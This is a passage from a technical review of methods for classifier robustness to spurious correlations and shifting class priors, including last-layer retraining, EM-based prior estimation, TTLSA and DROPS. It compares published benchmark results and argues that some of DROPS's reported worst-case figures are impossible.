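In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) propose Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which uses balanced data only for a network's final linear layer, the layer that turns features into class scores. DFR takes a network trained by ERM and replaces this layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

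For their main results, they took the balanced set from the validation data. On Waterbirds, this set has only 532 images, while the final layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features. To limit overfitting, they used a penalty that sets many weights to zero and averaged the fits from ten random balanced subsets. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
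|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Unlike group DRO, DFR needs group labels only for the validation set, but it uses that set to fit parameters as well as to choose settings.

### Does ERM learn the features that matter?

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute these results to the weights of the final layer. They claim that an ERM network usually learns the core features, such as the shape of the bird, even when it relies on the background. To test this, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on their usual background, then tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey.

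| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, yet it recognised birds almost as well as the others in images with the background removed. However, all four networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, so some of this ability may have come from that earlier training.

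In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used networks without pre-training. They stacked two small images. The top one, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature, and the bottom one, a harder image, was the core feature. When the top image always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% in the worst group. A logistic regression on their features could still recover the bottom image's class with high accuracy when it was a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or a truck. When the top image matched the label in 95% or 99% of training examples, recovery was close to the best possible for all three kinds of image. The claim therefore fails when the spurious feature is both perfectly reliable in training and much simpler than the core one.

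Refitting the last layer can also correct less than full retraining. An ordinary ImageNet network classifies only 21.4% of images by shape when shape and texture conflict. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. One possible reason is that networks can discard key attributes before the last layer (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024, *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*). In that paper, fitting a classifier to selected features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

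### Why refitting works

Earlier work had found that refitting the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as imbalanced as the training data, which suggested that the procedure itself corrects bias. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the explanation was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards their average. Majority groups would dominate that average, and refitting on fresh examples would avoid this problem. But they found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual length of training. They had also expected refitting to find the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, but it did not, even after ten times the usual number of steps.

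They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, holding the amount of data constant. To keep the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM networks on the examples that the two-stage method held out. Refitting clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was less balanced. The earlier gains at supposedly equal balance came partly from a poorly balanced ERM baseline and partly from the Waterbirds validation set, which is more balanced than the training set.

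At a given group ratio, refitting one layer gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network. Refitting therefore has no special advantage, but the result supports the claim that ERM learns the core features even from imbalanced data. If it had failed to learn them, refitting should have been much less accurate on the worst group than full training.

MultiNLI is again an exception, because worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite evidence that the best mixture for this dataset over-represents the majority groups. So equal priors are not always the best target for worst-group accuracy.

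Some methods are designed to provide the same benefit without group labels. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, refine a biased classifier on class-balanced data and weight misclassified examples by the model's uncertainty. They report significant gains across several types of data. However, their formula never gives a misclassified example more weight than a correctly classified one, so some of these gains may come from the class balancing.

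### What each method can change

The methods differ greatly in how much of the model they can adjust. The counts below are for a ResNet-50 with two classes, where only the difference between the two classes' scores matters.

| Method | What it adjusts | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc logit adjustment, DROPS | one constant per class | 1 |
| DFR | final linear layer | 2,049 |
| Group subsampling, CGD, group DRO | whole network | over 23 million |

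A small example shows why the step from the first row to the second matters. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 95% of each appear on their usual background. The network has two features. One, b, measures the bird and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The other, G, is +1 for water and −1 for land. If the noise in b does not depend on the background, the log-odds that an image shows a waterbird are

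2b + 2.94 · G

where 2.94 is log(0.95/0.05). With enough data, ERM learns these weights, and they are the best ones for the training conditions. They classify 99% of birds on their usual background correctly, but only 32% of the others.

No scaling factor can raise the worst-group accuracy above 32%, because any factor that raises accuracy for waterbirds on land lowers it for landbirds on water. Refitting the layer on equally sized groups sets the weight on G to zero and gives 84% accuracy in every group. Both methods use the same features, and the original probabilities were perfectly calibrated for the training data.

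Rescaling therefore works only if the features are usable, but usable features are not sufficient, and DFR's success is no evidence that a class constant would do as well. With two classes, a constant can raise worst-group accuracy only if one class's worst group is less accurate than the other's, because it improves accuracy on one class by reducing it on the other.

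## The case for estimating the new priors

Balancing and hedging both fix the scaling factors before the classifier receives any new data. But a classifier in use soon collects inputs from its new setting, and even unlabelled inputs carry information about the new priors. Supporters of estimation think it wasteful to ignore this information. Saerens and colleagues already described the choice between estimating the new priors and using the rule for the least favourable priors, which requires no estimate.

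Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays, of which 0.1% show the disease. For months the classifier predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, but in January the figure rises to 5%. The classifier is the same, so the patients must have changed. If X-rays of pneumonia still look as they did, this is prior shift, which researchers in this area usually call label shift.

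But the new rate of pneumonia is probably not 5%. If the classifier detects half of all cases, its false-alarm rate must be about 0.05%, because it predicted pneumonia in 0.1% of the earlier patients. Given these two rates, 5% positive predictions imply that 9.9% of the January patients have pneumonia.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

The same calculation works for any number of classes. A confusion matrix C records, for each true class j, the share Cᵢⱼ of its examples that the classifier assigns to class i. These shares depend only on what the examples of a class look like, so prior shift leaves them unchanged. The share of new inputs that the classifier assigns to class i is therefore

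Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ · q(j)

where q(j) is the new prior of class j. The user measures C on held-out labelled data, counts the predictions on the new inputs, and solves the equations for q. For example, suppose a classifier trained on two equally common classes gets 80% of each right and assigns 32% of new images to class 1. Then 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.32, so class 1 makes up 20% of the new images.

Saerens and colleagues already described this as the standard procedure. Lipton and colleagues added guarantees for modern classifiers. Their version works even if the classifier is biased or uncalibrated, as long as the matrix is invertible, which it isn't if the classifier cannot tell some classes apart. The squared error of the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the sample sizes, and it is larger for classifiers that confuse the classes more. In the example, if C is known exactly, the standard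 error is 7.8 percentage points with 100 unlabelled images and 2.5 with 1,000.

Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. If the classifier assigns every image in the sample to class 1, the estimated priors are 133% for class 1 and −33% for class 2. Sipka and colleagues give this example and report that negative estimates are common in practice. To avoid them, they search only among valid priors for those that make the observed prediction counts most likely.

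### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues proposed a different estimator, based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from the training priors and repeats two steps:

1. Apply the Bayes correction to the predicted probabilities of every new input, using the current estimate of the priors.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all the new inputs, and take the result as the next estimate.

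Suppose the classifier in the example gives class 1 a probability of 0.8 for the 32% of images that it assigns to class 1, and 0.2 for the rest. The first estimate of the prior is the average over all images, 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.392. Correcting for this prior changes the two probabilities to 0.72 and 0.14, which gives a second estimate of 0.325. The next two estimates are 0.284 and 0.257, and the sequence converges to 0.2.

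Each round makes the new data more likely under the estimated priors. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proved that the likelihood is concave, so every local maximum is also a global one. This answers a warning from Saerens and colleagues that the algorithm could stop at a merely local maximum.

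In Saerens and colleagues' artificial two-class data, estimating the new priors gave most of the accuracy gain that knowing them would. When class 1 made up 50% of the training set but 10% of the test set, the EM estimate was 14.7% and the confusion-matrix estimate was 18.1%. Accuracy was 93.6% with the EM estimate, 93.1% with the confusion-matrix estimate and 94.0% with the true priors. Both estimates erred towards the training prior, perhaps because the network was more accurate and more confident on its training data than on new data.

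### Why EM needs calibration

The two methods agree in the worked example only because the classifier has two possible outputs. Real networks output a range of probabilities, and a confusion matrix of predicted classes counts a prediction made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, attribute the confusion-matrix method's larger errors to this loss of information. In their experiments, its squared error was two to ten times that of EM-type estimation, depending on the size of the shift.

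However, EM relies on accurate probabilities. If the classifier in the example outputs 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, EM converges to 30% instead of 20%, and adding more images does not correct this. Estimating from the confusion matrix still gives 20%. Garg and colleagues show that, for a two-output classifier of this kind, EM's error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. They also prove that EM-type estimation converges to the true priors if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible.

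Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate the network first. They divide its log-scores by a constant, the temperature, and add a separate constant for each class, fitting these constants on held-out data. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated ratios of new to old priors, for the largest samples they tried. The CIFAR columns are for strong random shifts, and the last column is for a set of retinal photographs in which the share of healthy eyes rises from 73% to 90%.

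| Estimator | Calibration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | none | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 0.057 |
| Confusion matrix | none | 0.0009 | 0.44 | 0.026 |
| EM | temperature only | 0.0069 | 0.30 | 0.053 |
| EM | temperature and class constants | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| Confusion matrix | temperature and class constants | 0.0010 | 0.30 | 0.014 |

Without calibration, EM does worse than the confusion-matrix method, which here uses average probabilities instead of predicted classes. EM does better when the classifier is calibrated with a constant for each class. Calibrating with temperature alone often isn't enough, because it can leave some classes with probabilities that are too high on average. For mild shifts on CIFAR-100, a variant of the confusion-matrix method that penalises large departures from the training priors did slightly better than calibrated EM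 at the largest sample size.

### Estimation after imbalanced training

Alexandari and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks on balanced data, whereas rescaling is most often proposed for networks trained on imbalanced data. Sipka and colleagues tested networks trained on each kind of data. The table shows accuracy in per cent without their calibration step. "Constrained matrix" is their method, applied to average probabilities.

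| Training and test data | No correction | Matrix inversion | EM | Constrained matrix | True priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, imbalanced to balanced | 31.7 | 21.4 | 32.8 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Places365, imbalanced to balanced | 25.1 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| ImageNet, imbalanced to balanced | 34.3 | 19.0 | 34.6 | 35.9 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-100, balanced to imbalanced | 63.8 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
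| Places365, balanced to imbalanced | 58.2 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 88.1 |

After imbalanced training, plain inversion lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points. Calibration with class constants also lowered EM's accuracy on ImageNet, from 34.6% to 27.3%, which is below that of the uncorrected network. Sipka and colleagues suggest that the class constants may overfit the validation set.

In the first three rows, the last column also shows the result of logit adjustment when it assumes equal priors. Correctly guessing that the new data are balanced therefore gives results 0.6 to 4.5 points better than estimating the priors. In the last two rows, the network is already suited to equal priors, and only estimation improves the results, by up to 24 points.

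### Estimating class and attribute together

When group priors shift, estimating class priors alone is not enough. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) proposes *Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation* (TTLSA), which applies EM to the groups. The network predicts the class and the attribute jointly, so for Waterbirds it has four outputs instead of two. EM estimates the new group priors from unlabelled images, and the group form of the Bayes correction then gives each class's probability by summing over the attribute. The method assumes that images within each group look the same as before, and it requires attribute labels for training. An earlier method, *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier*, also attributed all change to subclass priors but treated the subclasses as unknown.

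Before adapting, Sun and colleagues apply logit adjustment to the four groups during training to discourage the network from relying on the attribute and neglecting other features. They then restore the training priors and calibrate the result with a temperature and a constant for each group.

Methods such as group subsampling aim for a classifier whose accuracy does not depend on how often each bird appears against each background. Sun and colleagues object that this discards evidence. If a photograph shows the bird poorly and 95% of waterbirds currently appear over water, the background is good evidence of which kind of bird it is. Using the background does harm only when the classifier relies on an outdated frequency.

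The two-feature bird example from the discussion of last-layer refitting shows how much this can matter. The optimal log-odds are 2b + log[ρ/(1 − ρ)] · G, where b is the bird feature, G is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and ρ is the share of birds on their usual background. The unadapted classifier below keeps the training value, ρ = 95%.

| Birds on usual background | Unadapted | Ignoring the background | Adapted | Adapted, rarer groups only |
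|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.0% | 84.1% | 96.0% | 32% |
| 80% | 85.8% | 84.1% | 88.8% | 62% |
| 50% | 65.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84% |
| 20% | 45.3% | 84.1% | 88.8% | 62% |
| 5% | 35.2% | 84.1% | 96.0% | 32% |

Adaptation restores the full 96% when the correlation reverses, because a water background then counts as evidence for a landbird. The background carries no information only at 50%, where adapting is no better than ignoring it. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the adapted classifier achieves its high average by getting most birds in the rarer groups wrong.

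### Colored MNIST and CheXpert

Sun and colleagues found this pattern in two experiments. In Colored MNIST, the classifier has to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the spurious attribute is whether the digit is red or green. They took two extreme distributions with opposite correlations between colour and class, and mixed them in 21 proportions from 0 to 100%. They trained on a 95:5 mixture and tested on all 21. TTLSA estimated the priors from batches of either 64 or 512 unlabelled images.

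Sun and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC of ERM fell steadily as the test mixture moved away from the training mixture, while the AUCs of group subsampling and logit adjustment stayed roughly flat. TTLSA's curve was U-shaped, touching the flat lines at the 50:50 mixture and rising above them on both sides. Using 512 images instead of 64 brought TTLSA closer to a version that used the true priors. The paper plots these results without listing the values.

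The second experiment used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the attribute was the patient's sex. Sun and colleagues again trained on a 95:5 mixture and tested on 21 mixtures of 512 images each. They fitted a logistic regression to features from a network pre-trained on other X-rays. The results showed the same three patterns.

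Such features make sex easier to detect than the disease, with an AUC of 0.973 against 0.861 for effusion, so a classifier can easily use sex as a shortcut, but EM can also track it well. When Sun and colleagues left out the calibration step, a large gap opened between TTLSA and the version with the true priors, so calibration mainly helps in estimating the priors. In both experiments they created the shift by changing the mixture of groups, which makes the method's central assumption true by design. They also acknowledge that using an attribute such as sex may be unacceptable or forbidden, regardless of its effect on accuracy.

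### What adaptation does to the worst group

Sun and colleagues also report results on the usual worst-group benchmarks. Their main table lists one combined method, but its worst-group figures come from the logit-adjusted network without EM and its averages from the network with EM. Their appendix gives the accuracy of both versions on every group, so the two can be compared directly.

| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
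|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, ERM | 85.8 | 80.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Worst group, group DRO | 88.0 | 87.4 | 76.8 | 79.7 |
| Worst group, logit adjustment without EM | 88.4 | 84.7 | 76.3 | 79.3 |
| Worst group, with EM | 93.7 | 51.3 | 63.8 | 74.9 |
| Average, ERM | 93.2 | 95.9 | 82.7 | 88.0 |
| Average, with EM | 95.2 | 95.6 | 82.6 | 85.0 |

The averages weight each group by its share of the test set. On CelebA, EM lowered worst-group accuracy by 33 points and still gave a slightly lower average than ERM. Blond men are as rare in the test set as in training, so a classifier that uses the current priors treats a male face as strong evidence against blond hair. This is correct when the goal is average accuracy, but it makes the classifier less accurate on blond men.

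Waterbirds is the only dataset where EM improved both measures, because the link between bird and background is much weaker in its test images than in its training images. The new priors can't explain the whole gain, though. Compared with the equal groups that logit adjustment assumes, the test priors favour landbirds. This should lower accuracy on waterbirds, but that accuracy rose by about four points on both backgrounds. Calibration or differences between the trained networks may explain the rise.

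### When the images change too

Some recent methods adapt a network during use, mainly to cope with changes in the images, such as blur or noise. Many recalculate the averages used to normalise the network's internal signals from each new batch of images. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, show that this fails when the class mix also changes, because a batch full of cats shifts the averages towards cats. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, the adapted network was less accurate than the original.

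The DART method learns the correction in advance. It draws batches with many different class mixes from the training data and trains a small module to correct the network's predictions on them. From a batch's average predicted probabilities and average confidence, the module computes a matrix and a set of constants, and applies them to the log-scores. Unlike scaling factors, the matrix can move probability between particular pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs. DART raised accuracy by 5.7 points at an imbalance ratio of 10 and by 18.1 points at 100.

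The module needs the confidence because an estimator that used only average predictions could mistake an extreme shift for none. As Jang and Chung made one class more dominant, the average prediction first moved away from equal shares for each class and then back towards them, because the network's predictions had all become less confident.

### Hedging or estimating

Estimation has a clear advantage when unlabelled data are plentiful and the priors don't change. In the earlier two-class example of hedging, when the rarer class made up 10% of cases, the hedged threshold fell 2.8 points short of the best possible accuracy and the unhedged one 0.9 points short. A sample of 100 unlabelled cases would give an estimate of the rarer class's share with a standard error of about 6 points, using the confusion matrix from the threshold for equal priors. An error of that size lowers accuracy by only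 0.3 to 0.7 points.

Hedging is the only option when there is no such sample, as with Zhang and colleagues' car camera, which has to work in each district as soon as it arrives. Sipka and colleagues also advise against estimating the priors from extremely few images, but how many is too few depends on the task. On a plant dataset with 10,000 species and only 2,072 test images, EM still raised accuracy from 38.0% to 41.4%.

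Correcting for a shift that has not happened can also do harm. Lipton and colleagues suggest testing for a shift first and correcting only if one is likely. Saerens and colleagues derived such a test from the likelihoods before and after EM. On their artificial data, it detected every shift of 10 points or more in all ten runs and gave no false alarms.

Drift is a harder problem, because estimates rely on past data. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer window of recent data reduces sampling error but makes the estimate less current. Suppose the classifier with 80% accuracy sees 100 images a week, and the share of class 1, now about 20%, rises by one point a week. One week of data gives a typical error of 7.8 points, and twenty weeks give 9.7, mostly from the delay. The best window, about five weeks, still gives a typical error of 4 points, and no window length helps if the priors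 can jump overnight.

TTLSA also needs attribute labels in training, while DROPS can use group labels from the validation set alone. Sun and colleagues filled in missing labels with a model's predictions and described the loss of accuracy as small. But with labels for only a sixteenth of the training data, worst-group accuracy before EM fell from 84.7% to 77.2% on CelebA and from 79.3% to 66.6% on CivilComments, though it rose on the other two datasets.

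The remaining disagreement is about the goal, so more data cannot settle it. Even if the new priors were known exactly, rescaling to them would leave accuracy low for blond men on CelebA, because they would still be rare. A user who needs a minimum accuracy for every group has to rescale to something other than the estimated priors.

### Using the estimate as the target prior

The two approaches can be combined by using the estimate as the target prior and setting the radius from its uncertainty. In the running example, the estimated share of class 1 is 20%. With 100 images, two standard errors either way cover shares from about 4% to 36%. The radius is the KL divergence from the estimate to the further of these ends, which is 0.10. With 1,000 images, the range narrows to 15–25% and the radius shrinks to 0.008.

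These radii are small compared with the 0.5 to 1.0 that worked well for Wei and colleagues on CIFAR-100. A problem with a hundred classes would need a larger radius than one with two classes, because there are more shares to estimate. Still, a large radius around a good estimate makes sense only if the user expects the priors to drift or doubts the assumptions behind the estimate. The user can allow for drift by including the priors they think could arise before the next update.

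This combination appears not to have been tested directly. DROPS takes its target as given, and the EM methods correct for their best estimate as though it were exact. In the closest experiment, Sipka and colleagues pulled the estimated priors towards equal shares. On ImageNet, where the test classes were equally common, this raised the accuracy of their constrained method from 35.9% to 36.6%. On imbalanced test data, it lowered a Places365 network's accuracy from 82.0% to 73.3%. Caution about an estimate can therefore greatly reduce accuracy if it pulls the priors in the wrong direction, which is a reason to centre the radius on the estimate itself.

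## Does rescaling match retraining on imbalanced classes?

Rescaling should do best when only the class frequencies change, since the correct adjustment in theory is then exactly one factor per class. Wei and colleagues tested DROPS in this case on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They removed training images to make some classes rare, with imbalance ratios of 10, 50 and 100, and measured accuracy on the original balanced test sets. They used the last 10% of the original training images as a balanced validation set, both to fit DROPS's factors and to choose the other methods' settings.

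All methods used the same 18-layer ResNet, training schedule and number of random seeds (five). DROPS and post-hoc logit adjustment rescale the outputs of an ordinarily trained network, while the other methods change the training. Focal loss gives easy examples less weight, LDAM enforces a wider margin for rare classes, and Balanced Softmax uses the number of training examples in each class to compute the predicted probabilities. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an imbalance ratio of 100.

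| Method | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, worst class | CIFAR-100, mean | CIFAR-100, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.28 | 36.00 | 37.96 | 0.00 |
| Focal loss | 46.23 | 28.16 | 26.53 | 0.00 |
| LDAM | 68.81 | 35.99 | 38.35 | 0.27 |
| Balanced Softmax | 35.55 | 22.63 | 41.21 | 2.58 |
| AdvShift | 69.41 | 44.70 | 38.44 | 2.05 |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 77.49 | 61.18 | 43.03 | 1.87 |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 77.94 | 63.16 | 43.68 | 3.39 |
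| DROPS | 80.15 | 71.62 | 43.20 | 8.61 |

On CIFAR-10, DROPS beats post-hoc logit adjustment by 2.2 points in mean accuracy and 8.5 points in worst-class accuracy. Both leads are more than three times the standard deviation across runs. On CIFAR-100, DROPS leads in worst-class accuracy but not in mean accuracy. Each class has only 100 test images, so this lead is about five images, and the model still misclassifies more than 90% of the worst class.

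DROPS's lead in worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the classes become more balanced. At an imbalance ratio of 10, DROPS reaches 82.22% and post-hoc logit adjustment 81.41%, a difference within the noise. On CIFAR-100, DROPS has higher worst-class accuracy at every ratio (25.98% against 16.21% at a ratio of 10), while the two methods' mean accuracies never differ by more than half a point.

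The higher mean on CIFAR-10 is surprising, because logit adjustment is already designed for equal priors, and hedging against a range of priors should slightly reduce accuracy when they are equal. Most likely, the factors computed from training counts are wrong for this network, and fitting them on validation images corrects them. If so, much of the benefit comes from fitting the factors to data, and a user could get it without hedging.

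### How strong are the rival methods?

AdvShift barely improves on ERM's mean accuracy, but it protects only against class priors near the training frequencies. Its best radius on ImageNet was 0.1. For comparison, equal class frequencies in CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 100 have a KL divergence of 0.91 from the training frequencies. These results are therefore weak evidence about adversarial training centred on equal priors, which Wei and colleagues did not test.

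The Balanced Softmax result on CIFAR-10 is probably an error or a failed set of runs. Accuracy falls from 78.76% at a ratio of 50 to 35.55% at a ratio of 100, whereas *Prior2Posterior* lists 84.90% for the same method at the latter ratio. The method also has the same formula as the logit-adjusted loss with τ = 1, which reached 77.49%. This leaves the logit-adjusted loss as the strongest retrained alternative in the table. It does about as well as its post-hoc form, so building the correction into training brought no clear benefit for this network.

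Wei and colleagues also report paired t-tests that pool the runs from all three ratios. A paired t-statistic must have the same sign as the average difference, but some of these do not. For 1.0-worst accuracy on CIFAR-100, the statistic for focal loss is +5.6, which would mean that focal loss beats DROPS, although it is more than 21 points lower at every ratio. For mean accuracy on CIFAR-100, the test against post-hoc logit adjustment favours DROPS with a p-value of 0.004, although logit adjustment is ahead by 0.02 points when averaged over the three ratios. The standard deviations across runs are a safer guide than these tests.

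### Five hundred images of a class that has fifty

The validation set contains much information about the rare classes that the training set lacks. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) list CIFAR-10 class sizes of 5,000, 2,997, 1,796, 1,077, 645, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50 at an imbalance ratio of 100. The validation set has 5,000 images, about 500 per class, so the five rarest classes have 891 training images and about 2,500 validation images. (If the validation images are removed from the pool first, the training counts are a tenth lower.) *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024) reports five training images for the rarest CIFAR-100 class at the same ratio. That class has about 50 images in the validation set.

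Wei and colleagues reply that DROPS uses only each class's accuracy on the validation set, and that the other methods also need these accuracies to choose their settings. But picking the best of a few settings uses much less information from the validation set than setting each class's factor from that class's accuracy.

A user with so many labelled images of rare classes could also train on them. Adding the validation images to the CIFAR-10 training set would give class sizes from 5,500 down to 550, reducing the imbalance ratio from 100 to 10. Wei and colleagues did not report such a run, but their results at a ratio of 10 suggest roughly what it would achieve. At that ratio, ERM reached 86.51% mean and 78.29% worst-class accuracy, well above what DROPS achieved at a ratio of 100. A network trained on the combined set would probably do somewhat worse, because the set would have fewer images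 of the middling classes and about 17,400 images in total instead of 20,400. Even so, rescaling looks like the better use of the images only when retraining would take too much compute or the user has no access to the network's parameters.

Class losses are worth measuring on images outside the training set, however many there are. *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* describes a training method, also based on KL divergence, that did not reliably improve worst-class accuracy on imbalanced CIFAR data and sometimes did worse than ERM. According to the paper, the class with the highest training loss is usually the rarest, but the class with the lowest test accuracy may be another, whose test images differ more from its training images, so the method can concentrate on the wrong class. DROPS is less exposed to this problem because its weights follow validation accuracy.

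### Fine-tuning on the same images

Wei and colleagues tested one other way of using the validation images. They trained the ERM network for another 2,000 steps on the validation set alone, updating either the whole network or only the last layer. With batches of 128 images, this is about 51 passes over the set.

| Accuracy (%) and imbalance ratio | CIFAR-10, 10 | CIFAR-10, 50 | CIFAR-10, 100 | CIFAR-100, 10 | CIFAR-100, 50 | CIFAR-100, 100 |
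|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, whole network | 87.80 | 82.66 | 79.68 | 57.24 | 48.22 | 44.80 |
| Mean, last layer | 87.58 | 80.32 | 75.84 | 57.08 | 46.68 | 42.96 |
| Mean, DROPS | 89.17 | 83.12 | 80.15 | 59.69 | 47.83 | 43.20 |
| Worst class, whole network | 75.48 | 68.32 | 65.06 | 18.60 | 10.10 | 7.40 |
| Worst class, last layer | 76.84 | 66.30 | 60.96 | 20.60 | 11.00 | 6.80 |
| Worst class, DROPS | 82.22 | 76.33 | 71.62 | 25.98 | 11.65 | 8.61 |

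The DROPS paper concludes that fine-tuning falls far behind DROPS in most cases. This holds for worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10, where DROPS leads by at least five points at every ratio, but not for mean accuracy under strong imbalance. At ratios of 50 and 100, fine-tuning the whole network comes within half a point of DROPS's mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and beats it on CIFAR-100 by 0.4 and 1.6 points. Only the 1.6-point lead is clearly larger than chance variation. DROPS still has higher worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 at these ratios, but by less than two points, which is too small to distinguish from noise with five runs.

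The control also puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Wei and colleagues still chose models using accuracy on the validation set, even though the network had now trained on those images. Fine-tuning also minimised the average loss, with no extra weight on the worst class. A user could fine-tune on half of the images and fit scaling factors on the other half, which would show whether the two improvements add up. The control does show that a few thousand balanced images help either method, and that rescaling works well for the little computation it needs.

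### An impossible column of results

Wei and colleagues' main table also has a column for 1.0-worst accuracy, where DROPS has its largest leads. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 100, for instance, it reaches 25.58%, against 14.34% for post-hoc logit adjustment. Some DROPS figures in this column are inconsistent with the rest of the table. The calculation that shows this is not in their paper, but it uses only their definition and figures.

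The adversary in δ-worst accuracy may choose any class priors within the radius, so every permitted choice gives an upper limit on the result. With ten classes, one choice is to put a weight of 0.689 on the worst class and 0.0346 on each of the others. Its KL divergence from equal shares is

0.689 · log(6.89) + 0.311 · log(0.346) = 1.33 − 0.33 = 1.00

so it lies within a radius of 1.0. If M is the mean accuracy and W the worst-class accuracy, the other nine accuracies add up to 10M − W. The 1.0-worst accuracy can therefore be at most

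0.689 · W + 0.0346 · (10M − W) ≈ 0.346 · M + 0.654 · W

This limit applies to each run and, because it is linear in M and W, also to averages over five runs. The table compares it with the published figures for CIFAR-10.

| Method and imbalance ratio | Mean | Worst class | Highest possible 1.0-worst | Reported 1.0-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROPS, 10 | 89.17 | 82.22 | 84.6 | 86.20 |
| DROPS, 50 | 83.12 | 76.33 | 78.7 | 79.40 |
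| DROPS, 100 | 80.15 | 71.62 | 74.6 | 75.46 |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment, 10 | 88.98 | 81.41 | 84.0 | 82.52 |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment, 50 | 82.48 | 72.00 | 75.6 | 73.84 |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment, 100 | 77.94 | 63.16 | 68.3 | 64.54 |

DROPS exceeds its limit at all three ratios, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. The seven other methods and the two fine-tuned networks stay below theirs at every ratio. Rounding error is far too small to explain the excess.

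A simple mix-up of radii does not explain the discrepancy either. The DROPS rows use a fitting radius of 0.9, but evaluating at 0.9 would raise the limit at a ratio of 10 only to 84.9%. A result of 86.20% would need a radius below about 0.48. Reverse KL would make the discrepancy worse, because at the same radius it lets the adversary put more weight on the worst class. The figures may come from different runs or from the validation set, but the paper does not report this. The code page has no explanation either, and still lists the CIFAR code as due "soon".

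On CIFAR-100, the same method gives a looser limit, because the adversary can put only 0.357 of the weight on the worst class. DROPS stays below this limit, so its figures are possible. At a ratio of 100, however, DROPS is only 5.5 points below its limit while post-hoc logit adjustment is 15.2 points below, which could indicate the same problem. The comparison of thirteen training radii also relies on this column, but it compares DROPS only with itself, so it may still hold if an error affects all the DROPS figures equally. The mean and worst-class columns are better evidence for comparing DROPS with other methods.

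### Later tests of post-hoc correction

Later papers mostly report mean accuracy, or separate averages for common, medium-frequency and rare classes. They show how well post-hoc correction works on average, but not whether DROPS's worst-class results hold elsewhere.

*Prior2Posterior*, a 2025 computer vision conference paper, makes the most direct comparison. It corrects a trained ERM network in two ways, using either the training counts or the average of the network's own predictions. It also continues training in a second stage with the logit-adjusted loss. The figures are mean accuracies in per cent, and those for the second stage are from the stronger of the paper's two versions.

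| Method and imbalance ratio | CIFAR-10, 10 | CIFAR-10, 100 | CIFAR-10, 200 | CIFAR-100, 10 | CIFAR-100, 100 | CIFAR-100, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
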